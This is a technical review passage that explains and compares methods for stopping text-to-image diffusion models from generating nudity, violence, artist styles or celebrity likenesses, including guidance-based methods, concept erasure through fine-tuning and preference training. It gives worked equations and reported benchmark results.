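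The images that pass Q16 but not the other judges may come from a general weakness of classifier gradients. The gradient points toward whatever raises the classifier's score, which can be a faint texture that no person would notice. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) concludes that nobody can fully eliminate such adversarial gradients without extra training, and that reducing them takes more runs of the network. Q16 also makes mistakes, and nothing in PNO pushes it to change an image further once Q16 rates the image safe. Peng and colleagues write that PNO offers "a guaranteed level of safety", but any guarantee can only apply to Q16's score.

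More than 60 per cent of the I2P prompts needed at most three rounds, which took under 20 seconds. PNO ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a consumer graphics card with less than 16 GB of memory, but the much larger FLUX needed an 80 GB data-centre card. According to Peng and colleagues, an image that is safe at the first attempt needs no extra computation, so a service with mostly harmless users would need additional rounds only occasionally.

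### The safe denoiser

Guidance by examples needs no classifier. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, start from the fact that the model's estimate of the finished latent is an average over everything the noisy latent could have come from. Divide the training images into safe and unsafe ones, and let w be the probability that the latent came from an unsafe one. The model's estimate d then mixes a safe estimate d_s and an unsafe estimate d_u:

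d = (1 − w)d_s + w d_u

Solving for the safe estimate gives:

d_s = d + β(d − d_u), with β = w / (1 − w)

Suppose w is 0.2 and, in one entry of the latent, d is 0.4 and d_u is 1.0. Then β is 0.25 and the safe estimate d_s is 0.4 + 0.25 × (−0.6) = 0.25. Mixing the safe and unsafe estimates gives 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.4, which matches d. In theory, a sampler that used d_s at every step would generate only safe images.

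Computing β exactly is impractical because it would require comparing the latent with billions of safe training images at every step. Kim and colleagues replace it with a constant times the latent's average closeness to a small set of unsafe reference images. For d_u, they use an average of the reference images, weighting each by how likely it is that adding noise to it would produce the current latent. With these approximations, the method loses its theoretical guarantee, and the constant needs tuning. In a two-dimensional example, halving the correct weight left some points in the unsafe region, while doubling it emptied both that region and the safe area around it.

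The sampler applies the correction only in roughly the first fifth of the noise schedule. Later, an average of unsafe pictures acts as structured noise and spoils the details.

With 515 nude reference images, the safe denoiser reduced the violation rate on MMA-Diffusion from 96.2 to 63.3 per cent. SAFREE alone reduced it to 60.1 per cent, and the two together reduced it to 46.9 per cent, so the reference images prevented some nudity that SAFREE's list of phrases missed. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts the same equation to diffusion models that write text.

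### Safety-Guided Flow and the early steps

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, treat each reference image as a source of repulsion. They measure the closeness of a sample x to a reference image y by exp(−‖x − y‖²/2h²), where h sets how far the repulsion reaches. The push on the sample is proportional to:

(average closeness) × (x − m)

Here m is the average of the reference images, weighted by closeness. With one reference image and h = 1, the push is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.03 at a distance of 3, so distant references hardly matter.

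The safe denoiser's correction has the same form, apart from a scaling factor. The researchers also try to include Shielded Diffusion, an earlier method that pushes the sample directly away from any reference image within a fixed radius. This match is looser because they show only that the two forces can be made equal at one chosen distance. Shielded Diffusion pushes hardest right beside a reference image, where the smooth force falls to zero.

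*Safety-Guided Flow* also gives an argument for pushing early. It tracks the sample's margin, or distance from the unsafe region, and derives a condition under which the margin is large enough by a given deadline. An early push contributes more to meeting this condition than an equal push later, because the model's own motion can enlarge the margin in the meantime. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it does not prove that late guidance fails. It also assumes that, near the border of the unsafe region, the push points away from the region and the model's own motion is weak, which the researchers admit is a strong assumption.

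The experiments support the conclusion more directly. Violation rates were lowest when the guidance covered only the first fifth or two fifths of the noise schedule. Applying it later raised the rates, and so did spreading the same total amount over more steps.

This seems to contradict Ban and colleagues, who found that a negative prompt in the first few steps can add the object it names, possibly because a text prediction cannot locate glasses until a face exists, whereas a reference picture already has a layout. Early guidance might also help with memorised images, on which Detect-and-Guide's delayed start failed. Kim, Kim and Park fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 until it reproduced its training pictures, then used them as references. Early guidance reduced the 95th percentile of similarity to the training images from 0.44 to 0.33 and improved the FID from 41.2 to 32.4. Guidance that continued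 to the end reduced the similarity slightly more, to 0.32, but the FID was 43.1.

For nudity, they added both methods to SAFREE and SLD, with the same 515 reference images. NudeNet was the judge.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| SLD + safe denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% |
| SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% |
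| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| SAFREE + safe denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% |

The safe denoiser and Safety-Guided Flow add little computation because neither needs a gradient through the network. Generating an image took 4.22 seconds with SAFREE, 4.24 with the safe denoiser added and 4.32 with Safety-Guided Flow. With 3,200 reference images, the times rose to 4.29 seconds for the safe denoiser and 4.70 for Safety-Guided Flow.

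The gains almost disappeared when Kil and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-VL as the judge. SAFREE alone had a safety rate of 75.4 per cent on MMA-Diffusion, compared with 73.5 when combined with the safe denoiser and 77.6 with Safety-Guided Flow. Some of the disagreement between judges may arise because Qwen3-VL is lenient toward topless figures. If the reference images mainly add clothes to these figures, only NudeNet would register the improvement. But Kil and colleagues also found little benefit beyond nudity. Across seven kinds of harm in I2P, the safe denoiser raised SAFREE's average safety rate from 54.5 to 57.6 per cent, while Safety-Guided Flow lowered it to 49.5.

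### Example-based spatial guidance

EBSG, a method by Kil and colleagues, uses example images only to find the unwanted content and uses text to steer. The operator divides a concept into families, such as naked bodies and sexual acts, and gives each family keywords, example images and a safe alternative. For "naked body", the alternative might be "clothed person".

EBSG compares the direction in which the prompt pushes the image with the direction of the unwanted concept, much as SP-Guard does. Once their cosine similarity passes a threshold, the guidance switches on and stays on. Cross-attention maps for the keywords and the example pictures then show where each family is forming, and each place in the latent goes to the family with the highest value. There EBSG adds this term to the noise prediction:

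strength × mask × (n_safe − n_harm)

The prediction n_safe comes from the family's safe keywords and n_harm from its unwanted ones, so the image moves toward a clothed person as well as away from a naked one. This probably explains why the person disappears entirely from so few of EBSG's pictures.

EBSG's safety rate was 84.2 per cent on MMA-Diffusion and 97.4 per cent on P4D, compared with 75.4 and 70.9 for SAFREE. Across the seven I2P categories it averaged 73.6 per cent, against 35.0 for the unprotected model, but its rate for illegal activity was only 46.7. When one model was used to suppress all seven categories at once, EBSG's average barely changed, at 73.1 per cent, while SAFREE's dropped from 54.5 to 41.9. All these figures are based on judgements by Qwen3-VL, whose ratings favoured EBSG.

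The example pictures matter most for harms that prompts seldom name. Removing them lowered EBSG's safety rate from 58.3 to 35.0 per cent for self-harm and from 88.3 to 71.7 per cent for violence, but raised it slightly for harassment. With 60 prompts per category, a difference of a few points means little. Even without pictures, EBSG averaged 65.0 per cent, more than any other training-free method in the test.

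EBSG needs two extra noise predictions per family at each step, so a long list of families makes it slow. Kil and colleagues offset this by taking fewer steps. With 10 steps, EBSG was at least as safe as the other training-free methods were with 50, and it ran about three times as fast.

### Keeping unsafe reference images

The safe denoiser and Safety-Guided Flow need their reference images every time they generate a picture. An operator therefore has to store hundreds of nude images to block nudity, or photographs of a private person to protect that person's face. An archive of child sexual abuse material, kept to block such material, would be illegal in most countries. Storing the references as latents would hardly help, because the decoder can turn them back into pictures.

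EBSG reduces the need to keep an archive of images. It can run without them, and when it does use them, it needs only CLIP embeddings that the operator computes once. Classifiers don't require the operator to keep an archive either, although someone had to collect unsafe images to train them.

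## How does fine-tuning remove a concept from a model's weights?

Concept erasure builds the protection into the model's weights. The main methods date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers still use several as baselines. The methods differ in what the model produces in place of the erased concept, and in whether the new weights come from training or from a formula.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned negative guidance into a training target. Their method, ESD, aims for a model in which an image x becomes less likely the more clearly it shows the concept:

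p_new(x) ∝ p(x) / p(concept | x)^η

The exponent η sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, p(concept | x) is proportional to p(x | concept) / p(x). Taking logarithms and gradients, as for classifier-free guidance, gives a noise prediction:

target = u − η(c − u)

Here u is the unconditional prediction and c is the prediction for a prompt that names the concept. Classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of c − u, while ESD subtracts a multiple of it.

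The training program makes two copies of the model and freezes one. At each step, the other copy partly denoises a random latent with a prompt such as "nudity". The frozen copy makes two predictions for that latent, one with the prompt and one without, and the program combines them into a target. It then adjusts the trained copy so that its prediction for "nudity" moves closer to that target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 steps with one latent each. They needed no images because the frozen copy already encodes the concept of nudity.

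Suppose that u = 0.10 and c = 0.30 in one entry of the latent. With η = 1, the target is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, and a well-trained copy returns this value when prompted with the concept. Guidance at a scale of 7.5 amplifies the change, giving a prediction of 0.10 + 7.5 × (−0.20) = −1.40, compared with 1.60 in the original model. The prompt now pushes the latent as far away from the concept as it used to push toward it. This assumes that u stays at 0.10, but fine-tuning could change it, because the same weights produce both predictions and the loss doesn't keep u fixed.

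ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the other layers. Gandikota and colleagues compared two pictures of similar cars made from different prompts. Cross-attention helped to form the car only if the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention, through which regions of the image influence one another, helped in both cases. ESD-x therefore suits erasing an artist's style, where the change should affect only prompts that name the artist. When the researchers erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, images in other artists' styles also lost some of their features. They wanted this broader effect for nudity, since many I2P prompts produce nude images without mentioning nudity.

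The main nudity test used all 4,703 I2P prompts. NudeNet found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 134 from ESD-u with η = 1, a cut of 83 per cent. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers had retrained on filtered data using 150,000 hours of processor time, still produced 417 such images. Higher values of η removed more nudity but did more harm to pictures of ordinary objects, which an image classifier recognised less often.

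| η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The FID on COCO captions was 14.50 for the original model, 13.68 at η = 1 and 17.27 at η = 3. The slight improvement at η = 1 may be because COCO contains no nudity.

A second count, which combined Q16 and NudeNet, was less favourable to ESD. On I2P's sexual prompts, ESD-u reduced the share of flagged images from 35 to 16 per cent, while SLD reduced it to 14 per cent at Medium and 6 per cent at Max. The same count supports the choice of layers, because at η = 3 ESD-u left 12 per cent of images flagged and ESD-x left 23. Erasing "nudity" reduced the rate on violent prompts only from 43 to 37 per cent, but erasing SLD's whole list of 20 terms reduced it to 24.

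Later measurements of ESD vary. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) used the same prompts and detector a few months later and reported a reduction of 64 per cent rather than 83, possibly because it counted different body parts. The 2026 I2P test by Kim, Cha and colleagues implies a reduction of 84 per cent, but attacks on ESD often succeeded in their Ring-A-Bell test, which contradicts the original paper's claim that nobody could circumvent the erasure.

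In a study with 13 participants, ESD-x removed artists' styles more effectively than SLD or a negative prompt. Participants looked at five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another image was by the same artist. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by a similar artist (3.16). After erasure, the average was 1.12 for ESD-x, 2.00 for SLD and 2.22 for a negative prompt. When the researchers erased a different artist, the imitations averaged 2.92 with ESD-x and 2.50 with SLD, so ESD-x also affected neighbouring styles less. The study covered only five artists and artistic topics.

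Whole classes of objects were harder to erase. For each of ten classes, the researchers trained an ESD-u model and generated 500 images per class. A classifier recognised the erased class in 12.6 per cent of images on average, down from 78.2, but its accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent. Erasing "French horn" removed nearly every horn but lowered accuracy on the other classes to 49.4 per cent. Erasing "church" removed the crosses but left most of the buildings, which the classifier still recognised as churches 54.2 per cent of the time.

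### Choosing what replaces the concept

ESD specifies what the picture should move away from, but not what should appear instead. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), the operator chooses the replacement, called the anchor concept. It is usually a broader category, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat (a cat famous from internet memes), "robot" for R2D2, or "painting" for Van Gogh.

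To erase Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and generated 1,000 images from them with the original model. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. The training program adds noise to a cat image and runs the network with both prompts, which gives the predictions N("cat") and N("Grumpy Cat"). It lowers this loss:

‖N("cat") − N("Grumpy Cat")‖

The program treats the model's prediction for "cat", N("cat"), as fixed, so only the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" has to change. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", training could still change how the model generates ordinary cats. To limit this, a second loss keeps training the model on the cat images with their original captions. Erasing one concept took about five minutes.

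Kumari and colleagues also tried training the model to be worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept. As training went on, the images turned into noise and images of related concepts got worse. When they used an anchor concept instead, pictures of the erased characters and styles moved to the anchor, as measured with CLIP, while pictures of similar ones changed little. For Grumpy Cat, the anchors "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae" worked as well as "cat".

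The researchers also used the method on eight images that Stable Diffusion had memorised from its training data. The anchors were paraphrases of the caption that triggered each copy. A copy detector flagged 60.1 per cent of the generated pictures as close copies before fine-tuning and 0.3 per cent afterwards. But many paraphrases also produced the memorised image, so the researchers had to choose those that did so least and filter the copies out of the pictures used for fine-tuning. The same problem could arise with nudity, because an operator who picks "person" as the anchor trains the model on whatever it already associates with "person", including any nudes.

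*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, by Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), uses u itself as the target, so no anchor has to be chosen. Their method, SDD, trains the model to behave as if the prompt were empty. Here u is the trained copy's own prediction for an empty prompt, which the program treats as fixed at each step. A second copy, whose weights are a running average of the trained copy's, generates the training latents, so these show whatever the training has not yet removed. The researchers argue that ESD's negative guidance often fails to remove the concept and that nobody can say what should replace nudity or violence.

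The effect of each target is easiest to see after guidance is applied. Suppose again that u = 0.10, c = 0.30, the anchor's prediction is 0.26, and the guidance scale is 7.5.

| Target | Prediction after training | After guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Anchor (concept ablation) | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| Empty prompt (SDD) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Negative guidance (ESD, η = 1) | −0.10 | −1.40 |

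The anchor preserves most of what the prompt contributed, so a request for Grumpy Cat still gives a cat. With the empty prompt as the target, the word contributes nothing, and the cat probably disappears unless the rest of the prompt implies one. ESD pushes past the empty prompt toward pictures as unlike the concept as possible, which could be anything. (*EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, describes ESD as mapping the concept to an empty prompt, but that would be true only at η = 0.)

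In *All but One*, Hong, Lee and Woo (2023) report that ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something unrelated, and that both ESD and SDD change the layout and content of other pictures. They say concept ablation instead affects nearby concepts. Kumari and colleagues had seen this themselves when removing Van Gogh slightly degraded some imitations of Monet.

Hong and colleagues trace part of the damage to the shared weights behind u and c. Their loss, leaving out the scaling factors, treats the two separately:

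‖(c_new − u_new) − (a − u)‖² + λ‖u_new − u‖²

Here a is the original model's prediction for the replacement concept. The first term changes only what the prompt adds to the picture, and the second keeps the unconditional prediction unchanged. They recommend about 200 training steps, compared with about 1,000 for ESD and SDD. They also warn that a replacement brings its own associations. Replacing "bubble gun" with "gun", for example, may produce scenes of war, so their method transfers only the strongest part of the replacement's signal.

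The operator can also specify the concept to erase with a learned token instead of an ordinary word. In the full version of their method, Kim, Jung and colleagues had people judge or rank images that the model generated for the concept. They trained a scoring model on these judgements, then used textual inversion to turn the 50 highest-scoring images into a new token. Fine-tuning then targets this token, which may capture what people object to better than the word "nudity" does.

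Erasure also depends on wording. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting until they erased that phrase too. When they trained only the text embedding, a small misspelling of the name brought the concept back, which did not happen when they trained the cross-attention layers. Erasure with ESD-x extended only partly to synonyms. After researchers erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", each in a separate model, prompts that named the tower still produced it in 38 of 100 images on average, down from 79.

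### Unified Concept Editing

ESD and concept ablation need hundreds of training steps because they work on the model's output, which depends on the weights in a complicated way. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) reports that such methods often erase concepts strongly but require a lot of computation. The key and value matrices in cross-attention simply multiply each token's vector, so an operator can directly calculate the weights that give the desired output. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, does this in less than a minute.

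Let W₀ be one of these matrices before the edit and W the same matrix afterwards. For each concept x that the operator wants to erase, W should give the output that W₀ gave for a replacement x*. For each concept y on a list of concepts to keep, the output should stay the same. UCE minimises the total squared error:

Σ ‖Wx − W₀x*‖² + Σ ‖Wy − W₀y‖²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

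Σ (Wx − W₀x*)xᵀ + Σ (Wy − W₀y)yᵀ = 0

Collecting the terms with W on one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the new matrix:

W = (Σ W₀x*xᵀ + Σ W₀yyᵀ)(Σ xxᵀ + Σ yyᵀ)⁻¹

The program applies this formula to the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. For an artist, x* is the embedding of something like "art". For nudity, it is the embedding of an empty prompt.

An example with two dimensions and one output shows what happens to concepts that are on neither the erase list nor the keep list. Suppose the original weights are (1, 1). The operator wants to erase the concept at (1, 0), so that its output falls from 1 to 0, and keep the concept at (0.8, 0.6), whose output is 1.4. Erasing the first concept requires the first weight to be 0. Keeping the second then requires 0.6 times the second weight to equal 1.4, so the new weights are (0, 2.33), and both conditions hold exactly.

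An unlisted concept at (0.9, 0.436) lies between the other two. With the new weights, its output falls 24 per cent, from 0.9 + 0.436 = 1.34 to 0.436 × 2.33 = 1.02, even though its cosine similarity to the protected concept is 0.98. The output of a concept at (0, 1), which has nothing in common with the erased one, rises from 1 to 2.33 because the edit had to more than double the second weight to make up for the loss of the first.

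The formula also requires a matrix to have an inverse. Stable Diffusion 1.4's token vectors have 768 dimensions, and if the lists contain fewer independent vectors than that, there is no inverse and many different weight matrices fit the lists equally well. The version of UCE in *Empty SPACE* (2026) therefore has a third term, which guarantees the inverse and helps to preserve other concepts. An earlier method, TIME, used the penalty λ‖W − W₀‖², which discourages any change to the weights. With λ = 0.1, the weights in the example become (0.19, 1.84). The concept at (0, 1) now rises only to 1.84, but the erased concept still has an output of 0.19, the protected one falls from 1.4 to 1.26, and the unlisted one ends slightly lower than before, at 0.98.

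UCE removed less nudity than ESD-u but changed other pictures less. On the I2P prompts, UCE reduced NudeNet's count by 49 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for ESD-u. For COCO captions, the LPIPS distance from the original model's pictures was 0.12 for UCE, 0.18 for ESD-x and 0.23 for ESD-u. UCE's CLIP score was 31.26, almost the same as the original model's 31.32.

UCE erased named objects more thoroughly than ESD-u, the reverse of their order on the I2P prompts. On the same ten classes as in the ESD tests, the classifier recognised the erased class in 2.6 per cent of UCE's images, compared with 12.6 per cent for ESD-u. UCE's accuracy on the other classes was 79.8 per cent, slightly higher than before the edit, although the researchers had not put them on a list of concepts to keep. The order probably reversed because every prompt in the object test named the object, so the erased concept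 had to pass through the matrices that UCE edits. Many I2P prompts never mention nudity, so editing the word's keys and values has less effect on them. In the 2025 test by Weng, Liao and colleagues, UCE also erased named concepts better than ESD, though both methods erased less than in the earlier tests.

### Erasing many concepts at once

An operator who lets artists opt out may have hundreds of names to remove, and UCE can do this in one calculation. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and listed the rest as artists to keep. They then generated images from 30,000 COCO captions.

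| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

Up to 100 erasures, the images still looked realistic and matched their captions, but they differed more and more from the original model's. By 500, the model had largely stopped following captions unrelated to artists. The researchers suggest that a model needs some critical number of artists to generate images well. A simpler possible explanation, based on the least-squares formula, is that each erasure adds another condition to the same few matrices, and every condition slightly disturbs unlisted concepts.

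UCE looked much better than its rivals at this scale, but the rivals were trained only briefly. ESD and SDD damaged the model when they ran for 1,000 steps on each artist in turn, and concept ablation deteriorated after 1,000 steps in total. The researchers therefore capped ESD and concept ablation at 1,000 steps for the whole list and SDD at 700. With 100 artists, that is at most ten steps per artist, so weak erasure is to be expected.

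MACE, a method from 2024, combines training with a formula. It trains a separate LoRA adapter for each concept. LoRA is a common technique that leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction D, the product of two narrow matrices. Each adapter deals with one concept only, so the erasures do not disturb one another during training. Simply adding up 100 corrections would spoil this, because each would also act on the other 99 concepts. MACE instead fuses them with a least-squares calculation like UCE's. In outline, it looks for a single matrix W that gives each concept x the output its own adapter would have given:

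Σ ‖Wx − (W₀ + D)x‖² + terms for the concepts to keep

UCE uses the replacement concept's old output as the target, while MACE uses an output that training has already shaped for the concept being removed. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) says MACE can remove up to 100 concepts at once, but takes a lot of compute because each concept needs its own training run.

Fine-tuning can remove different types of concepts. In one example from *MACE* (2024), a single edited model removes both Bill Clinton's likeness and the style of the painter Brent Heighton when the same prompt asks for them. In another, the method removes Donald Trump's likeness from a fast model that needs only four denoising steps.

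### Erasing one concept after another

UCE and MACE both work best if the operator knows the full list of concepts to erase in advance. Real requests arrive over time, and the obvious response is to apply each new edit to the already edited model. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, tested this by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time, with another 100 to keep. They had a multimodal model name the person in each picture, and they also generated images for 1,000 COCO captions. SPEED is a newer relative of UCE, and CEASE is the researchers' own method.

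| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Kept celebrities recognised | CLIP score, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.52 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 21.96 |
| Concept ablation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.26 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.15 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.14 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.24 |

UCE's perfect score on the erased celebrities doesn't show that it removed them selectively, because in the researchers' examples it produced black images or noise whatever the prompt. Concept ablation still produced recognisable everyday scenes but lost all the celebrities it should have kept. ESD lost most of those celebrities too, and nearly a quarter of its pictures of the erased celebrities were still recognisable.

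Wu, Lu and colleagues explain the damage by looking at a single edit with UCE's kind of formula. Erasing one token changes the value matrix by αβᵀ, a column vector times a row vector. For any other token x, the output shifts in the direction α by an amount that depends on the overlap between β and x. The list of concepts to keep makes this shift small for the listed tokens only. After N edits, the squared size of the total shift is a double sum over all pairs of edits i and j:

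Σᵢ Σⱼ (βᵢ·x)(αᵢ·αⱼ)(βⱼ·x)

N terms pair an edit with itself (i = j), and about N² pair two different edits. Suppose that each of 100 edits shifts the output for an unrelated token by 0.1. The total shift is 0.1 × √100 = 1 if the shifts are all perpendicular to each other, and 0.1 × 100 = 10 if they all point the same way.

The shifts tend to point the same way partly because edits to similar concepts tend to have similar directions α. The edits also share a replacement, since every celebrity becomes "a person", and each edit can slightly change the output for "person" itself. Once that output has drifted far enough, prompts for celebrities erased much earlier produce noise instead of ordinary people.

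CEASE adds a constraint to address each cause. First, every edit must leave the output for "person" unchanged. Second, if earlier edits already noticeably affect the new target, CEASE removes the part of the new edit that points in the main directions of the earlier ones. When added to SPEED, the first constraint alone reduced the FID on COCO captions, measured against the original model's images, from 107.2 to 48.6. The second alone reduced it to 59.7, and both together reduced it to 46.2.

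Accumulated shift does not fully explain why UCE's pictures were far worse than CEASE's. When the researchers measured the shift directly, it ended slightly lower with UCE than with CEASE, both for unrelated captions and for an erased celebrity. (Their graph plots UCE's shift at twice its measured size, which puts it above CEASE's.) But for "person", the shared replacement, UCE's shift was about a thousand times as large as CEASE's, so drift in the replacement may matter more than the total. CEASE also did well on styles and on characters and objects, though 11.8 per cent of the characters and objects remained recognisable. The tests stop at 100 edits and cover only Stable Diffusion models.

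Another 2026 method, from *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information*, removes artists' styles one by one. The paper reports that no erased style came back after later edits, but its only evidence is example pictures, which cannot rule out an occasional return.

Many operators can avoid the problem by keeping the original weights and every earlier request, then recalculating the whole edit whenever a new request arrives. With UCE, this takes under a minute. Erasing 100 artists in one calculation lowered UCE's CLIP score on COCO captions by 4 per cent in the 2023 test, while erasing 100 styles one after another lowered it by 47 per cent in the 2026 test. The tests used different lists of concepts to keep, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Redoing the whole edit is slower for methods that train on each concept,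 and impossible for someone who has only the edited model.

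## Can a model be trained toward permitted images instead of away from a word?

A model trained to stop responding to "nudity" may still respond to "naked" or "erotic". In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) argue that word-based training makes a model act as if it doesn't understand the prompt, but doesn't remove its ability to draw the picture. They train on images instead, because nobody can list every alternative wording in advance.

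If a model is trained only to avoid an image of a naked woman in a forest, it may also lose the ability to generate women and forests. Park and colleagues therefore pair the unsafe image with one of the same woman, clothed, in the same forest, so that the two differ only in the nudity the model should stop generating.

### Learning from preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs. Researchers developed it for language models and later adapted it to image models as Diffusion-DPO. Normally people choose the better of two images for the same prompt. Safety training can skip this step because the safe image is always treated as the better one.

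Training should make the safe image more likely and the unsafe one less likely. Calculating an image's exact probability is impractical, since it would mean adding up every denoising path that leads to the image. Diffusion-DPO uses the error in the noise prediction instead, because a low error on an image roughly means that the model is likely to generate it. If E is the squared error of the model in training and E₀ that of a frozen original, the loss is:

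−log sigmoid(−β[(E_safe − E₀_safe) − (E_unsafe − E₀_unsafe)])

The loss falls as the model gets better at denoising the safe image and worse at denoising the unsafe one. If the error falls by 0.001 on the safe image and rises by 0.003 on the unsafe one, the term in square brackets is −0.004. With β = 500, the loss is then 0.13, down from 0.69 at the start of training.

A lower value of the parameter β lets the model move further from the original. With β = 250, the same change gives a loss of 0.31, and the two errors have to move twice as far apart to bring the loss down to 0.13.

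The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it can be low even when the model has become worse at both images. If the error rises by 0.002 on the safe image and by 0.006 on the unsafe one, the loss is also 0.13.

### DUO: pairs made by editing

Park and colleagues' method, DUO, makes its image pairs with an editing technique called SDEdit. It generates an unsafe image, adds some noise, and denoises it again with guidance away from "naked" and toward "dressed". The noise leaves the coarse layout intact, so the new image resembles the original. Replacing the unsafe word in the prompt worked less well because it often changed unrelated parts of the image.

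DUO trains a LoRA adapter but leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged, so that the change depends as little as possible on the prompt. It also penalises any change in the model's prediction for pure noise, which contains no unsafe picture yet. Without this penalty, a low β made images from ordinary captions unrecognisable.

In the researchers' tests, DUO blocked nearly 90 per cent of attempts to generate nudity with each of three attacks. Its FID on COCO captions was 13.59 at β = 250, almost the same as the original model's 13.52. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) retrained DUO at four values of β. They tested it for nudity with 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts and NudeNet, and for violence with 150 I2P prompts and Q16. The LPIPS values are apparently for the same prompts, so some of the change in the images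 is intended.

| β | Nudity: violation rate | Nudity: LPIPS | Violence: violation rate | Violence: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56% | 0.20 | 81% | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 28% | 0.23 | 39% | 0.18 |
| 500 | 7% | 0.30 | 25% | 0.37 |
| 250 | 10% | 0.46 | 39% | 0.68 |

Lowering β from 2,000 to 500 makes the pictures safer but less like the originals. At 250, the pictures change much more, but the violation rates are higher than at 500. For violence, Q16 may be flagging some badly distorted images as disturbing.

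Violence was harder to remove than nudity because it covers many different things. Park and colleagues split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, trained an adapter for each, and merged the adapters.

One of the three attacks, Concept Inversion, requires access to the weights. It uses textual inversion to find a new token that makes the protected model reproduce unsafe images. With DUO, these tokens produced completely corrupted pictures, which count as successful defences. Park and colleagues found it hard to block this attack reliably without such corruption.

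Preference training has since reached faster models, in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026).

### AlignGuard: 723 concepts

In *AlignGuard*, originally called SafetyDPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended preference training to 723 harmful concepts in the same seven categories as I2P. A language model wrote unsafe prompts, then reworded each one to remove the harmful element while changing as little else as possible. The image model they wanted to protect generated a picture from each version. This gave 23,690 pairs, and they used 15,690 for training. Park and colleagues had rejected this kind of rewording because it changes too much of the picture. But it is much easier to automate, and with thousands of pairs the accidental differences may average out.

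From each pair, the model learns to prefer the safe image both when it receives the unsafe prompt and when it receives the safe one. Leaving out the training with the safe prompt raised the violation rate from 7 to 16 per cent and lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions from 32.3 to 30.8.

Liu and colleagues also trained the model to prefer images that serve as refusals. When the preferred image was black, the violation rate was 21 per cent and the FID rose from 71 to 85. When it was the unsafe picture with a warning sign on top, the violation rate was 16 per cent. A safe version of the same scene therefore seems to be a better target than a refusal.

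Whether an object is harmful can depend on the scene. A knife is fine in a kitchen but not in a picture of harassment. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each category, expecting it to learn such distinctions more easily, and then merged the seven into one. To do this, they ran 100 unsafe prompts through every adapter and copied each neuron from the adapter in which it was most often the most active. The merged adapter had an average violation rate of 7 per cent, compared with about 20 for a single adapter trained on everything. (The paper prints 16 for the single adapter, but its results by category average 20.)

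The separate adapters were less specialised than their design suggests. On sexual prompts, the adapter trained on hate had a violation rate of 11 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the one trained on sexual content. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the categories, but the adapters may also have learned to make tamer pictures in general.

The AlignGuard paper compares its method with others on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using Q16 and NudeNet to detect unsafe images. The test prompts come from CoProV2, the paper's own test set, and Unsafe Diffusion, which contains 932 prompts written by people.

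| Method | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
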